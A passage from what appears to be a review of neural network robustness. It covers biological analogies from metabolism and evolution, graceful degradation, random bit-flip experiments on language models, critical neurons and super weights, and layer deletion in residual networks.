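After correcting for guessing, the weak model gets 0.40 and the strong one 0.77. The correction hardly matters for Phi-3.5-mini under random bit flips. Its figure falls from 0.984 to 0.977 if guessing would score 25% on that science test.

*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) reports an extreme case. One of its comparison networks, trained with a simple form of adversarial training on its weights, scored between 10% and 14% at every attack size. Its accuracy barely changed as the attacks grew, but it was always close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

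### Choosing a reference

Biologists have struggled for decades to decide what to compare a robust organism with. De Visser and colleagues explain that it should be compared with its ancestor from before the robustness evolved, which is usually unavailable. Some researchers have instead compared different traits of the same organism. In fruit flies, random DNA insertions changed the traits that matter most for fitness less than they changed other traits, which looked like evidence of evolved robustness. A critic replied that the traits may depend on different numbers of genes, and that random insertions could therefore hit some traits more often than others.

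Researchers can sometimes compare evolved bacteria directly with their ancestor. Elena and Lenski put 12 random insertion mutations into a strain of *E. coli* that had evolved for 10,000 generations in the laboratory, and the same mutations into its ancestor. The mutations were no less harmful in the evolved strain. De Visser and colleagues suggest that either robustness had not evolved, or it had evolved only against the kinds of mutation that occur naturally, which insertions do not represent. The second possibility shows that a test of robustness needs the right kind of perturbation as well as a good reference.

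Hermisson and Wagner point out in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness* that the right reference also depends on the hypothesis. To test whether selection favoured robustness for its own sake, researchers compare an organism with close genetic neighbours that have the same trait. If the robustness is intrinsic to the trait, those neighbours will be just as robust, and a difference will appear only in comparison with ancestors whose trait was different. For neural networks, this means holding ability fixed when testing whether something adds robustness beyond learning the task, and letting ability vary when testing whether learning the task produces robustness.

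An untrained network with the same architecture can help separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. The comparison can use how far each network's output moves when a weight changes, but not how much accuracy each one loses, because the untrained network already performs at chance.

A less-trained network is a more informative comparison, provided one looks at absolute performance as well as the drop. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small language models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. This alone could be a floor effect, since a better model has more to lose. But the perplexity after the noise fell with longer training only up to a point, then rose. Beyond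 that point, longer-trained models were better when intact but worse when damaged, which a floor effect cannot explain. This counts against the idea that learning a task well brings robustness to weight damage, though the models had at most 90 million weights.

Comparing a trained network with a smaller one tests whether spare capacity explains its robustness. Controlling for size can reverse a conclusion, as two studies of *E. coli*'s metabolism show. Both compared it with random networks of chemical reactions that could also support growth. *Evolutionary Plasticity and Innovations in Complex Metabolic Reaction Networks* (Matias Rodrigues and Wagner, 2009) concluded that *E. coli*'s robustness was typical of such networks, but its sample contained mostly larger networks, which can lose more reactions and still support growth. *Genotype networks in metabolic reaction spaces* (Samal, Matias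 Rodrigues and colleagues, 2010) gave every random network 831 reactions, the same number as its model of *E. coli*, and found the bacterium unusually robust (p = 0.001 for growth on glucose).

The comparison with random networks matched for size is the better one. On glucose, *E. coli* can do without any single one of 74.5% of its reactions, and the matched networks average about 71.5%. Nearly all of the bacterium's robustness is therefore expected of any working network of its size. Random networks with 300 reactions average only about 15%, so surplus reactions seem to account for most of the robustness.

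The most direct comparison is with a network that lacks the suspected source of robustness. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) used such a comparison to test the claim that transformers are inherently more robust image classifiers than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks are an older design that slides small filters across the picture. Earlier studies had compared a transformer with 86 million weights to a convolutional network with 25 million, and some had also trained the two differently. Bai and colleagues chose a transformer with 22 million weights, which matched the convolutional network's accuracy of about 77%. When an attacker pasted textured patches over up to a tenth of the image, the transformer classified 47.7% of images correctly and the convolutional network 19.7%.

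The transformer had been trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another and is meant to prevent overfitting. When Bai and colleagues trained the convolutional network with CutMix too, its score under attack rose to 49.1%, so the architecture had contributed little, if anything. The transformer's robustness to patches was still unengineered, because nobody had added CutMix for that purpose, but its training had included something very similar to patches.

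The transformer still scored higher than the best-trained convolutional network on a set of unusually difficult photographs after the matching, at 12.2% against 6.3%. But even this advantage depended on which convolutional network it was compared with. A year later, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found that newer convolutional designs could be as robust as the leading transformers, and that neither kind was clearly better.

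### Ruling out aims and examples

Standard training steps such as CutMix can prepare a network for a perturbation without anyone planning it. *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) makes a similar point about damage inside a network, naming dropout and also weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so simulates changes to the weights. Few networks have been trained without either, so an experimenter has to check how a network was trained before calling its tolerance of such damage a surprise. For perturbed inputs, the experimenter can test on kinds of input that the developers kept out of training.

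Testing a network trained without dropout can show whether dropout is necessary for self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights, trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers at random. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly made up for it, so dropout is not necessary for this self-repair.

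The self-repair may still not be intrinsic, because some other factor may be responsible. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families and sizes but could only speculate about why it occurs. Each factor that an experiment rules out makes an intrinsic origin somewhat more likely, though the list of possible factors is open-ended.

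### Testing where robustness came from

Another approach is to look for a prediction that differs depending on the origin of the robustness. In biology, the congruence hypothesis gives a fairly clear one. If tolerance of gene loss is a side effect of adapting to varied surroundings, organisms that can live on more kinds of food should also survive more gene losses.

Libiseller-Egger and colleagues tested this with computer models of metabolism for 53 strains of *E. coli* and its relative *Shigella*, 406 of *Salmonella* and 30 species of fungi. They measured flexibility by counting the carbon sources on which each model could grow. For robustness they calculated the probability that random mutations would stop growth on glucose, if each reaction had a chance p of failing. When p is small, this is roughly

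F ≈ m · p

where m is the number of essential reactions, those whose loss is fatal by itself. With p set to 1 in 10,000, about 290 essential reactions give a failure probability of 2.9%.

The average was 2.87% for *E. coli* and *Shigella*, 2.62% for *Salmonella* and 1.04% for the fungi. Within each group, robustness did not correlate with the number of carbon sources. Most *E. coli* models had nearly the same failure probability, although some could use 167 carbon sources and others 186. This is probably because each additional carbon source adds only about three reactions, mostly for carrying the substance into the cell, and so creates few new routes through the network.

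Libiseller-Egger and colleagues warn against comparing the fungi with the bacteria, although the fungi look far more robust. The fungal models had to produce only 44 components to count as growing, compared with 68 for the *E. coli* models. When the researchers gave a standard *E. coli* model the fungal list, its failure probability fell from 2.89% to 1.53% without any change to its metabolism. A benchmark can mislead in the same way if one network has an easier task than another.

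This is good evidence against a simple version of congruence, with two reservations. The strains within each bacterial group are close relatives that differ little in flexibility, so a weak effect would be hard to see, and the main comparison used growth on glucose alone. Soyer and Pfeiffer (2010), in *Evolution under Fluctuating Environments Explains Observed Robustness in Metabolic Networks*, simulated evolution and found that networks from changing environments did tolerate gene loss better, most clearly on a rich medium. But the advantage disappeared when they counted the harm from gene loss over all the environments in which the networks had evolved, and further evolution in a stable environment removed it completely. They call this robustness "apparent", since a gene that seems dispensable in one environment may be essential in another.

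In *Decoupling Environment-Dependent and Independent Genetic Robustness across Bacterial Species*, Freilich, Kreimer and colleagues (2010) separated the two kinds of dispensability by simulating 487 bacterial species in 487 environments. Reactions that were dispensable in some environments and essential in others rarely exceeded 20% of the total, and generalist species had more of them. Most reactions were dispensable in every environment where the species could live. Their share depended little on how many environments the species could live in, but it correlated with growth rate and with the production of specialised chemicals.

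Freilich and colleagues also looked for signs that selection had favoured robustness for its own sake, and found none. One would expect intense radiation to strengthen any such selection, but two species that live with it could do without 74% and 77% of their reactions, close to the average of 75%. Congruence therefore seems to explain part of the robustness, and an intrinsic origin fits the larger part better, though the evidence is correlational and comes from simplified models.

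A similar study of neural networks would take many models trained with the same recipe and test whether those that tolerate noisy inputs better also tolerate flipped bits better. A clear correlation among models of equal ability and size would favour a common cause. If there were no correlation, tolerance of flipped bits would probably need its own explanation.

### Matching the test to the claim

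Suppose that a language model has N = 7 billion weights, k of which are critical, meaning that corrupting any one of them ruins the model. An experimenter corrupts one weight at random, tests the model, repairs it and repeats this n times. The chance of hitting at least one critical weight is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If one weight is critical, 100,000 trials have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of finding it. At one trial per second, the experiment takes 28 hours. Reaching a 50% chance would take 111 years, even if no weight were tested twice.

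The same experiment is quite informative about the average case. If all 100,000 trials pass, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 weights in 100,000 are critical, so a random fault will almost certainly do no serious harm. But in a model with 7 billion weights, that limit still allows up to about 210,000 weights that could each ruin the model, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the worst case. It also provides no evidence about simultaneous faults, which could affect any of more than 24 billion billion pairs of weights.

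Testing a worst-case claim requires a deliberate search for disturbances that cause failure. For damaged weights, the experimenter can estimate which weights affect the loss most and corrupt those first. For altered inputs, the experimenter can follow the gradient and, if the network has a defence, adapt the attack to it. Finding no failure does not prove the claim, but it is much stronger evidence than passing random trials.

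The strength of the attack matters too. Bai and colleagues first attacked their two ordinarily trained classifiers by changing pixel values by at most a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and the convolutional network 17.8%, a difference that could be mistaken for a modest natural advantage. At 4 steps, a standard strength in such tests, both scored 0%.

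### Results that would refute the claim

- An average-case claim fails if perturbations drawn at their real frequencies cost the network as much of its above-chance performance as they cost a reference of equal ability.
- A worst-case claim fails if anyone finds a single perturbation in the stated class that pushes performance below the stated level, however long the search took.
- A claim that the robustness is unengineered fails if it disappears once developers remove the steps aimed at the perturbation. If it disappears when they remove only incidental examples from the training data, the robustness was unengineered but learned from practice.
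- A claim that the robustness is congruent with a particular measure, such as dropout, fails if equally able networks trained without that measure are just as robust.
- A claim that the robustness is intrinsic fails in its strict form if one network learns the task equally well and turns out fragile. The weaker claim, that robustness is typical of networks that learn the task, fails only if such fragile networks are common.

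## Random and targeted damage inside a network

### Graceful degradation

In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units instead of symbols and rules, argued that neural networks could survive damage without special preparation. Because a network spreads what it has learned over many connections, losing a few should make it slightly worse at everything instead of erasing any one thing. They called this graceful degradation. Their model was the brain, where neurons die without any obvious loss of function.

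Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, distinguish graceful degradation from fault tolerance in the strict engineering sense. A network degrades gracefully if its accuracy falls gradually as damage grows, but fault tolerance requires it to keep meeting its specification. A network that loses half a point of accuracy with each broken unit degrades gracefully, yet it may fail its specification when the first unit breaks. This distinction probably explains part of the early dispute, because the connectionists mostly claimed a gradual decline and some of their critics wanted a guarantee.

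The early results also differed from one another. Kulakov and colleagues cite a finding that Hopfield networks, a type of memory popular at the time, can withstand losses of up to 40%. But *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* (1989) examined manufacturing faults in the same kind of network and concluded that neural structures are "not by definition fault tolerant". How much damage the networks withstood depended heavily on the type of fault and the information stored.

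A short calculation shows why the stored information matters. Each unit in a Hopfield network is either +1 or −1, and it repeatedly takes whichever value the weighted votes of the other units favour. Suppose the network has N units and stores P random patterns in the standard way. The votes for the right value then exceed the typical interference from the other patterns by a factor of √(N/P). If a random share f of the connections breaks, the factor becomes

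√( (1 − f) · N/P )

With 1,000 units and 20 patterns, breaking 40% of the connections lowers the factor from 7.1 to 5.5, and a unit still almost never goes wrong. With 130 patterns, close to the most such a network can hold, the same damage lowers the factor from 2.8 to 2.1. About 16 units then go wrong at the first step instead of 3, and their errors cause more at the next. Damage that is harmless when the memory is nearly empty is therefore serious when it is full. A connection stuck at a high value is worse than a broken one, because it still affects the unit it feeds into.

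Similar doubts arose about feedforward networks, in which signals pass from layer to layer, as in most modern networks. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* (1990) used character recognition as its example and concluded that fault tolerance is "not self-evident" and needs a suitable learning scheme. Bolt's University of York thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks* (1992), asked in its subtitle whether neural networks are inherently fault tolerant. Piuri's *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (2001) concluded that they are not, because they cannot tolerate several of the simplest and most common faults.

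Kulakov and colleagues also mention work in which tolerance varied with the training algorithm and even with the network's initial state. This counts against the strict claim that robustness to damage is intrinsic, but not against the weaker claim that it is typical of trained networks. There is some evidence against the obvious explanation for such robustness, which is spare capacity. When Carter and Segee pruned trained networks, the smaller networks usually tolerated faults about as well as the originals, though not always.

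A network needs many copies of its internal units to be guaranteed to survive any single fault. Phatak and Koren's *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets* (1995) analysed how many. Suppose a decision depends on the sign of a unit's output, which is +1 or −1, and a fault can lock the unit at the wrong value. If the correct output is +1 and one of k copies is faulty, the outputs add up to (k − 1) − 1 = k − 2. This is positive only if k is at least 3, so the network needs at least three copies, as in triple redundancy. Phatak and Koren found that most networks need considerably more, but that ordinary networks have good partial tolerance without any replication.

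*Fault and Error Tolerance in Neural Networks* (Torres-Huitzil and Girau, 2017) reviews this literature and divides faults into permanent, transient and intermittent ones. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes most earlier studies as purely empirical or limited to simple networks. A newer review, *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), covers 220 articles published since January 2019.

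### How much depends on one unit

The connectionist argument is about averages. If N units contribute equally to an output, losing one removes 1/N of it, or 0.1% with 1,000 units. But if one unit contributes half the output, losing it removes half, however many other units there are.

Random faults make the comparison more interesting. Let the units' contributions be c₁, c₂, … c_N, all positive and adding up to 1, and let each unit fail independently with probability p. Then

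average loss = p

variance of the loss = p(1 − p) · (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_N²)

How the units share the work affects the variance of the loss but not its average. The variance is proportional to the sum of the squared shares, which is 1/N when N units share equally and 1 when one unit does everything. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and each fails independently with probability 0.001. If the units share equally, the network loses about 0.1% of its output on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1%. If one unit does everything, the network loses all its output one time in 1,000 and nothing otherwise. An experimenter who reports only the average over random faults will give both networks the same score.

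El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, turned the argument into a guarantee for the worst case. Their simplest network has one layer of neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1, and adds up these outputs after multiplying each by a weight. Suppose that users need the answer to be within ε of the truth, and that the intact network gets within a smaller distance ε′. If w_max is the size of the largest output weight, the network can lose any k neurons as long as

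k ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

The result follows because a dead neuron outputs zero, so losing one changes the network's output by at most w_max, and losing k changes it by at most k · w_max. The network can tolerate an extra error of ε − ε′. If its error must stay within 0.1 and is at most 0.05 before any damage, it can lose any five neurons when the largest weight is 0.01. When the largest weight is 0.5, the formula allows no losses, even if every other weight is tiny. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also proved that no better guarantee is possible from these quantities alone, because the neurons that die may be the ones with the largest weights, and they may all be fully active on the same input.

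A network with the fewest neurons that can do its job cannot lose any of them and still do it. But developers know the function they want only through training examples, so they cannot calculate that minimum and usually build a larger network. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call this over-provisioning. The tolerance it provides is unengineered if developers chose the larger network because it learns better. However, over-provisioning protects against every small set of neuron losses only if the extra neurons reduce the largest weight.

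Dead neurons are a mild kind of fault. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also considered neurons that send arbitrary values, and showed that no network tolerates even one of these unless something limits how large a value a connection can carry. With several layers, each later layer can multiply an error by up to

K · N · w_max

where K is the greatest steepness of the neurons' response, N is the number of working neurons in the layer and w_max is now the largest weight coming into it. With K = 1/4, N = 1,000 and w_max = 0.1, the factor is 25, and five such layers could multiply an error almost ten million times. This requires every neuron to pass on the error at full strength and in the same direction, so a bound of this kind is far too pessimistic about random faults in a deep network.

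El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore analysed random failures directly. They proved that the variance of the output error is proportional to p/n, where n is the width of the layer, under three conditions. Faults must be rare, at most about 1 in 1,000. Layers must have at least about 100 neurons. Neighbouring neurons must compute nearly the same thing, so that widening a layer gives a finer-grained version of the same network. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because although duplicating neurons satisfies it, ordinary training generally does not. They therefore added terms to the loss that encourage neighbouring neurons to be alike.

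With those terms in place, the variance did fall as 1/n on handwritten digits, but this tolerance was engineered. A smaller test of ordinary networks compared three standard image classifiers on a single picture, and the networks with wider layers tolerated random failures better.

They also found one effect that is nearly intrinsic. Training stops near a point where a tiny change to the weights neither raises nor lowers the average loss, so tiny random changes do almost no harm on average. Any network that has finished training should have this property, but it applies only to small disturbances, not to large ones such as the loss of a neuron that carries half the output.

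### Random bit flips in language models

Experiments are needed to show whether large language models resemble the evenly divided network or the one with a dominant unit. The bit-flip experiments by Huang and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on random damage. Besides Phi-3.5-mini, they tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight chat model and Google's Gemma-7B on 13 tasks covering reasoning, several languages, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped one bit in either a weight or an activation, while the model was reading the prompt, producing its first token, or producing a random later token. They repeated each trial at ten random places per question. The models always chose the most probable token, so any change in the output came from the flip.

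Averaged over the three models, the largest loss was 4.25 percentage points on the multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming. Most combinations of task, timing and type of flip lowered scores by less than 2 points. The largest losses for single models were slightly higher, at 4.65 points for Phi-3.5-mini on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 5.31 points for Gemma on a programming test.

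These losses are larger than they seem. Gemma solved only 32.22% of the programming problems when intact, so it lost about a sixth of its score. Phi-3.5-mini answered 84.00% of the BoolQ questions correctly when intact and 79.35% with one bit flipped. If guessing scores 50%, it lost 14% of its advantage over guessing.

That figure is for activations flipped while the model generated the first token. On multiple-choice questions, flips do the most harm at that point because the first token is usually the answer, and later flips made practically no difference. On programming tasks, flipped weights did more harm than flipped activations because they kept affecting every later token. When the flip happened while the model processed the prompt, accuracy averaged 38.23% for weights and 40.18% for activations, compared with 42.43% for the intact models. Some tokens also mattered much more than others.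 In one mathematics problem, flips at most of the tested positions left the answer correct nearly every time, but flips at two positions lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

#### Which bit flips

Most of the damage seems to come from flips in the top bit of the exponent. Float16, the 16-bit number format used in most of these tests, has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Nearly all weights are between -1 and 1, and the top exponent bit of any such number is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping the last digit bit changes the number by at most a tenth of a percent.

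When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit in Phi-3.5-mini's activations as it read BoolQ questions, accuracy fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. Flips at the other positions gave results between 80.46% and 92.89%, on both sides of the intact score, so there must be several points of noise in these figures. Still, the arithmetic is suggestive. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, which by itself would lower average accuracy by

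(84.00 − 62.79) / 16 ≈ 1.33 points

and the loss they measured for random flips of this kind was 1.29 points. The other fifteen positions apparently do next to nothing on average.

A model's tolerance of bit flips depends heavily on its number format. Models tolerated flips best when they stored numbers as integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. In an 8-bit integer, no flip can move a value by more than half the available range. The exponent in bfloat16 has eight bits, so flipping the top one multiplies a small number by 2¹²⁸, and 0.01 becomes roughly 3 × 10³⁶. Float32 has the same size exponent but twice as many bits, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the worst one, which may be why it did better than bfloat16. This pattern fits El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's result about neurons that send arbitrary values, if the format's range is treated as the limit on what a connection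 can carry. Developers usually choose a format for speed, memory and stable training, so any tolerance that comes with it is congruent at best.

#### Where the flip happens

Flips in the early and middle blocks did less harm than flips near the end. Phi-3.5-mini scored between 81.26% and 82.21% on the science test ARC with the flip in one of its first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with the flip in one of the last three. The other two models also did worse when the flip was in the last three or four blocks. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that normalisation, residual connections and nonlinear functions damp the error as it passes through subsequent blocks, and an error near the end has few blocks left to pass through.

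The damping is modest. The intact model scored 85.20%, and a flip in the first 29 blocks still lowered the score by 3 to 4 points, compared with about 5 in the last three. The damping is a passive effect of the architecture, separate from the active compensation that researchers have seen when they remove whole layers.

Within a block, the shape of the layer made a larger difference. Each block of Phi-3.5-mini has one layer that widens the list of activations from 3,072 numbers to 16,384 and another that narrows it again. Huang and colleagues found that, in the last block, flips in the widening layer did the least harm of any they tested. Flips in the narrowing layer reduced BoolQ accuracy to 76.78% for Phi-3.5-mini, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma, losses of 7 to 10.5 points. They explain that widening spreads an error over many numbers and narrowing concentrates it. The averaging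 argument applies here too, because one wrong number among 16,384 usually contributes less to the result than one among 3,072. Another reason may be that the narrowing layer's output is added directly to the residual connection's running total, without being shrunk first.

Spare weights also reduced the damage from weight flips. A larger relative of Phi-3.5-mini uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, or experts. On ARC, flipping a weight while the model read the prompt lowered this model's score by 0.66 points and Phi-3.5-mini's by 1.38. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active on these tasks, so many of the flips hit weights that were not in use. Flipped activations harmed both designs about equally. The router was very sensitive to errors, but it holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so random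 flips rarely reach it.

When Huang and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to ten, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on ARC under flips rose from 78.46% to 81.76%, while its accuracy without flips hardly changed.

These results all concern one fault at a time. Two flips in the same weight lowered Phi-3.5-mini's average over the 13 tasks from 63.97% to 61.92%, but the study did not test faults in several weights at once. Error-correcting memory also repairs many single flips before they reach a model, so the faults that get through may be worse than those in these experiments.

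### Critical neurons and super weights

Random flips rarely hit the router in a mixture-of-experts model, and they are even less likely to hit the most important parts of an ordinary model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. In every model, masking a small set of neurons (setting their outputs to zero) raised perplexity at least tenfold. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, has more than 1.1 billion neurons by their count, and masking three of them raised its perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400. Its scores on all seven benchmarks they tried fell to zero. At least one of these benchmarks is multiple-choice, where random guessing would score well above zero, so the model was presumably no longer giving recognisable answers.

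Single weights can be just as important. Earlier researchers called individual weights whose removal ruins a model "super weights". *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) replicated the effect in five models. Setting just one weight to zero in Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on an easier version of ARC from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would score.

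The table gives some of the results on text from Wikipedia. Subramanian and colleagues removed weights, and Qin and colleagues masked neurons.

| Model | Parts removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 weight | 8.08 | too large to compute |
| OLMo-1B | 2 weights | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 weights | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 neurons | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
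| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 neurons | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13 neurons | 8.46 | 2.67 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 neurons | 7.40 | 101 |

The severity varies widely. Gemma-7B chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave each token equal probability would have a perplexity of 256,000. The damaged Gemma's perplexity is far higher, which means it makes confident but wrong predictions. Qwen2.5-32B needed 45 masked neurons to reach a perplexity of 101, just above the threshold of 100 that *Rotated Robustness* uses for catastrophic damage. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 after it lost two weights, yet it still answered 60.5% of the easier ARC questions correctly, down from 73.3%. A model that has lost most of its ability to predict text can evidently still pick the likeliest of four given answers.

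#### Collapse at the last neuron

The collapse is abrupt. Qin and colleagues give the example of a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model naming the capital of France. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron masked and 46% with two masked. With the third masked, the probability fell to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked above "Paris".

Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons in two smaller models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the intact perplexity was 17.9. Masking any one neuron raised it to at most 18.5, masking any three raised it to at most 24.9, and masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Qin and colleagues suggest that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. But the neurons may instead be backups for one another, which fits the results at least as well. If each neuron needed the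 other three, masking one should have broken the circuit. Instead, any one of the four seems able to keep the model working. If so, training has produced unplanned redundancy, but it is confined to four neurons.

Tests with random damage would almost never reveal this weakness. When Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 random neurons in three models of about 70 billion weights, perplexity rose only gradually. The chance that 1,000 neurons drawn at random from 1.1 billion include all three critical ones is less than one in 10¹⁷. An experimenter would have to mask 79% of the neurons to have an even chance of hitting all three. Testing every neuron separately would not reveal the weakness either, if the three back each other up as the four in Llama-3.2-1B do.

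#### Large weights that turned out not to matter

Subramanian and colleagues also removed the two largest weights from each of five models for which they had no list of known super weights, with no measurable effect. One of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B, which collapses when it loses two known super weights. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The researchers conclude that the super-weight effect does not apply to every language model.

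The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in the same version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that Subramanian and colleagues tested, and masking 11 of them raised perplexity from 12.37 to 401. They also found critical sets of four neurons in versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B further trained to follow instructions, whereas Subramanian and colleagues tested the versions without that training. The five models may have no single critical weight, but at least one has a small critical set of neurons, and probably three do.

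Overflow in the number format does not seem to explain the collapse. Qin and colleagues repeated the test on three models with 16, 32 and 64 bits per number and got almost the same perplexities each time. Their critical neurons also stayed the same after further training and across texts in different languages, as long as the text was longer than about ten tokens. Most of the critical neurons were in the narrowing layers, where Huang and colleagues had found random flips to be most harmful. It is less clear why training concentrates so much importance in so few places, but the ordinary training loss does not penalize it.

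### Robust yet fragile

Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-7B appear in both the random and the targeted experiments. A typical random bit flip lowers Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by a point or two, but silencing 13 chosen neurons out of about 190 million makes its language ability collapse. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle used the phrase "robust yet fragile" for systems that withstand most disturbances very well but are severely damaged by a few.

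Carlson and Doyle's standard example is a forest. A forester wants as much timber as possible from land where sparks fall more often in some places than in others. Firebreaks stop fires but take up space where trees could grow, so the forester cuts many where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. Ordinary fires then burn very little, but a spark in one of the areas with few firebreaks burns a huge tract, and so does a fire that gets through a gap in a firebreak. Carlson and Doyle called this highly optimized tolerance. In their account, the robustness causes the fragility, because a designer who devotes limited resources to the expected disturbances has less left for the others.

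The explanation fits language models less well than the description does. Nobody optimised these models to withstand random bit flips, so such optimisation cannot be what made them fragile to targeted damage. An airline network with a few large hubs may be a closer comparison. Closing a random airport rarely disrupts much, because most airports are small, but closing a hub strands passengers across the network. This pattern requires only that traffic is concentrated, so it would arise even if no airport had ever closed.

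The two explanations lead to different predictions about training with random damage. If Carlson and Doyle's trade-off applies, preparing a network for random faults might make it more fragile in other ways. If concentration is the problem, such training should spread the work more evenly and reduce both weaknesses. Kulakov and colleagues cite evidence that faults during learning distribute information more evenly over the weights. This supports the second explanation, but the evidence comes from small networks.

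The random and targeted results are compatible because random damage measures the average case and targeted damage measures something close to the worst case. Setting one particular weight to zero lowers Mistral-7B's score on the easier ARC test by 55 points. Because the model has 7 billion weights, this adds less than a hundred-millionth of a point to the average drop from removing one weight at random.

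The fact that damage to three neurons can bring down a language model conflicts with the simplest version of the connectionist explanation, in which the network divides its work evenly. Most of the network does seem to behave roughly as the connectionists expected, with many small contributions and a gradual decline under random masking. But the network's tolerance also depends on having so few critical parts that random damage seldom hits them. This protects it well against random faults such as those caused by cosmic rays, but hardly at all against someone who can choose which weights to corrupt.

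Because so few weights are critical, protecting them takes little memory. Storing three copies of six weights adds practically nothing, whereas storing three copies of a whole model triples the memory it needs. Similarly, for random flips, Huang and colleagues proposed adding an arithmetic check only to layers that narrow the list of activations or keep its length. These layers account for about 31% of the matrix arithmetic, and the researchers estimated that checking them would prevent between 80% and 90% of the accuracy loss. Protecting individual weights works only if the engineer knows which ones are critical, and these aren't always the largest, since the five models that lost their largest weights were unharmed.

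## Self-repair and recovery during operation

Researchers can often delete an entire layer from a running language model and still get sensible predictions, although damage to three chosen neurons can disable one. How much damage a network can tolerate depends on how it keeps working after losing a part. It could have a spare copy of that part, the work could be spread so widely that no single part matters much, or the remaining parts could change what they do to compensate.

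### Spare copies, distributed robustness and compensation

Biologists make a similar distinction. In *Robustness and evolution*, Félix and Wagner (2008) separate redundancy, in which several parts have the same function, from distributed robustness, which can exist even if no two parts do the same job. In one of their examples of redundancy, three cells normally form a small worm's egg-laying organ, and three others can replace a defective one. Metabolism, with its alternative routes to the same product, is a likely case of distributed robustness. Wagner compared the two causes in genetic and metabolic networks and concluded that distributed robustness matters at least as much as duplicate genes.

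Félix and Wagner count feedback loops as distributed robustness. In neural networks it is useful to treat compensation separately, because one can measure it. The blocks of a transformer add their outputs to a running total, so the score y that the model gives to an answer is roughly a sum of contributions c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. Removing part k changes the score by

Δy = −cₖ + (sum of the changes in all the other contributions)

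If the robustness is purely distributed, cₖ is small and the other contributions don't change after the removal. If there is compensation, cₖ may be large, but the other contributions change to offset its loss. A spare copy can work either way, running all the time like the modules in a triple-redundant computer or starting only after a failure like a standby generator. Performance after the removal can't distinguish these cases on its own, so an experimenter also has to measure what the remaining parts contribute before and after.

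### Removing whole layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two trained image classifiers. One was a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer feeds only the next. The other had 110 layers, most of them grouped into 54 modules with a residual connection around each. Deleting any single layer of VGG reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the level of guessing. Deleting a module from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, although the few modules that reduce the image's resolution mattered somewhat more. With ten modules deleted, the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly. Shuffling the order of the modules also lowered accuracy only gradually. The network had not been trained to tolerate these changes, since Veit and colleagues never dropped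 layers during training.

They explained the result by counting the routes that a signal can take. With two modules f₁ and f₂ and input x, a residual network computes

x + f₁(x) + f₂( x + f₁(x) )

The signal can pass through or bypass each module, so two modules give four routes and n modules give 2ⁿ. Deleting one module closes half of these routes, whereas VGG has only one route, which a deletion would close. Deleting ten of 54 modules leaves about one route in a thousand, but that is still 2⁴⁴ routes.

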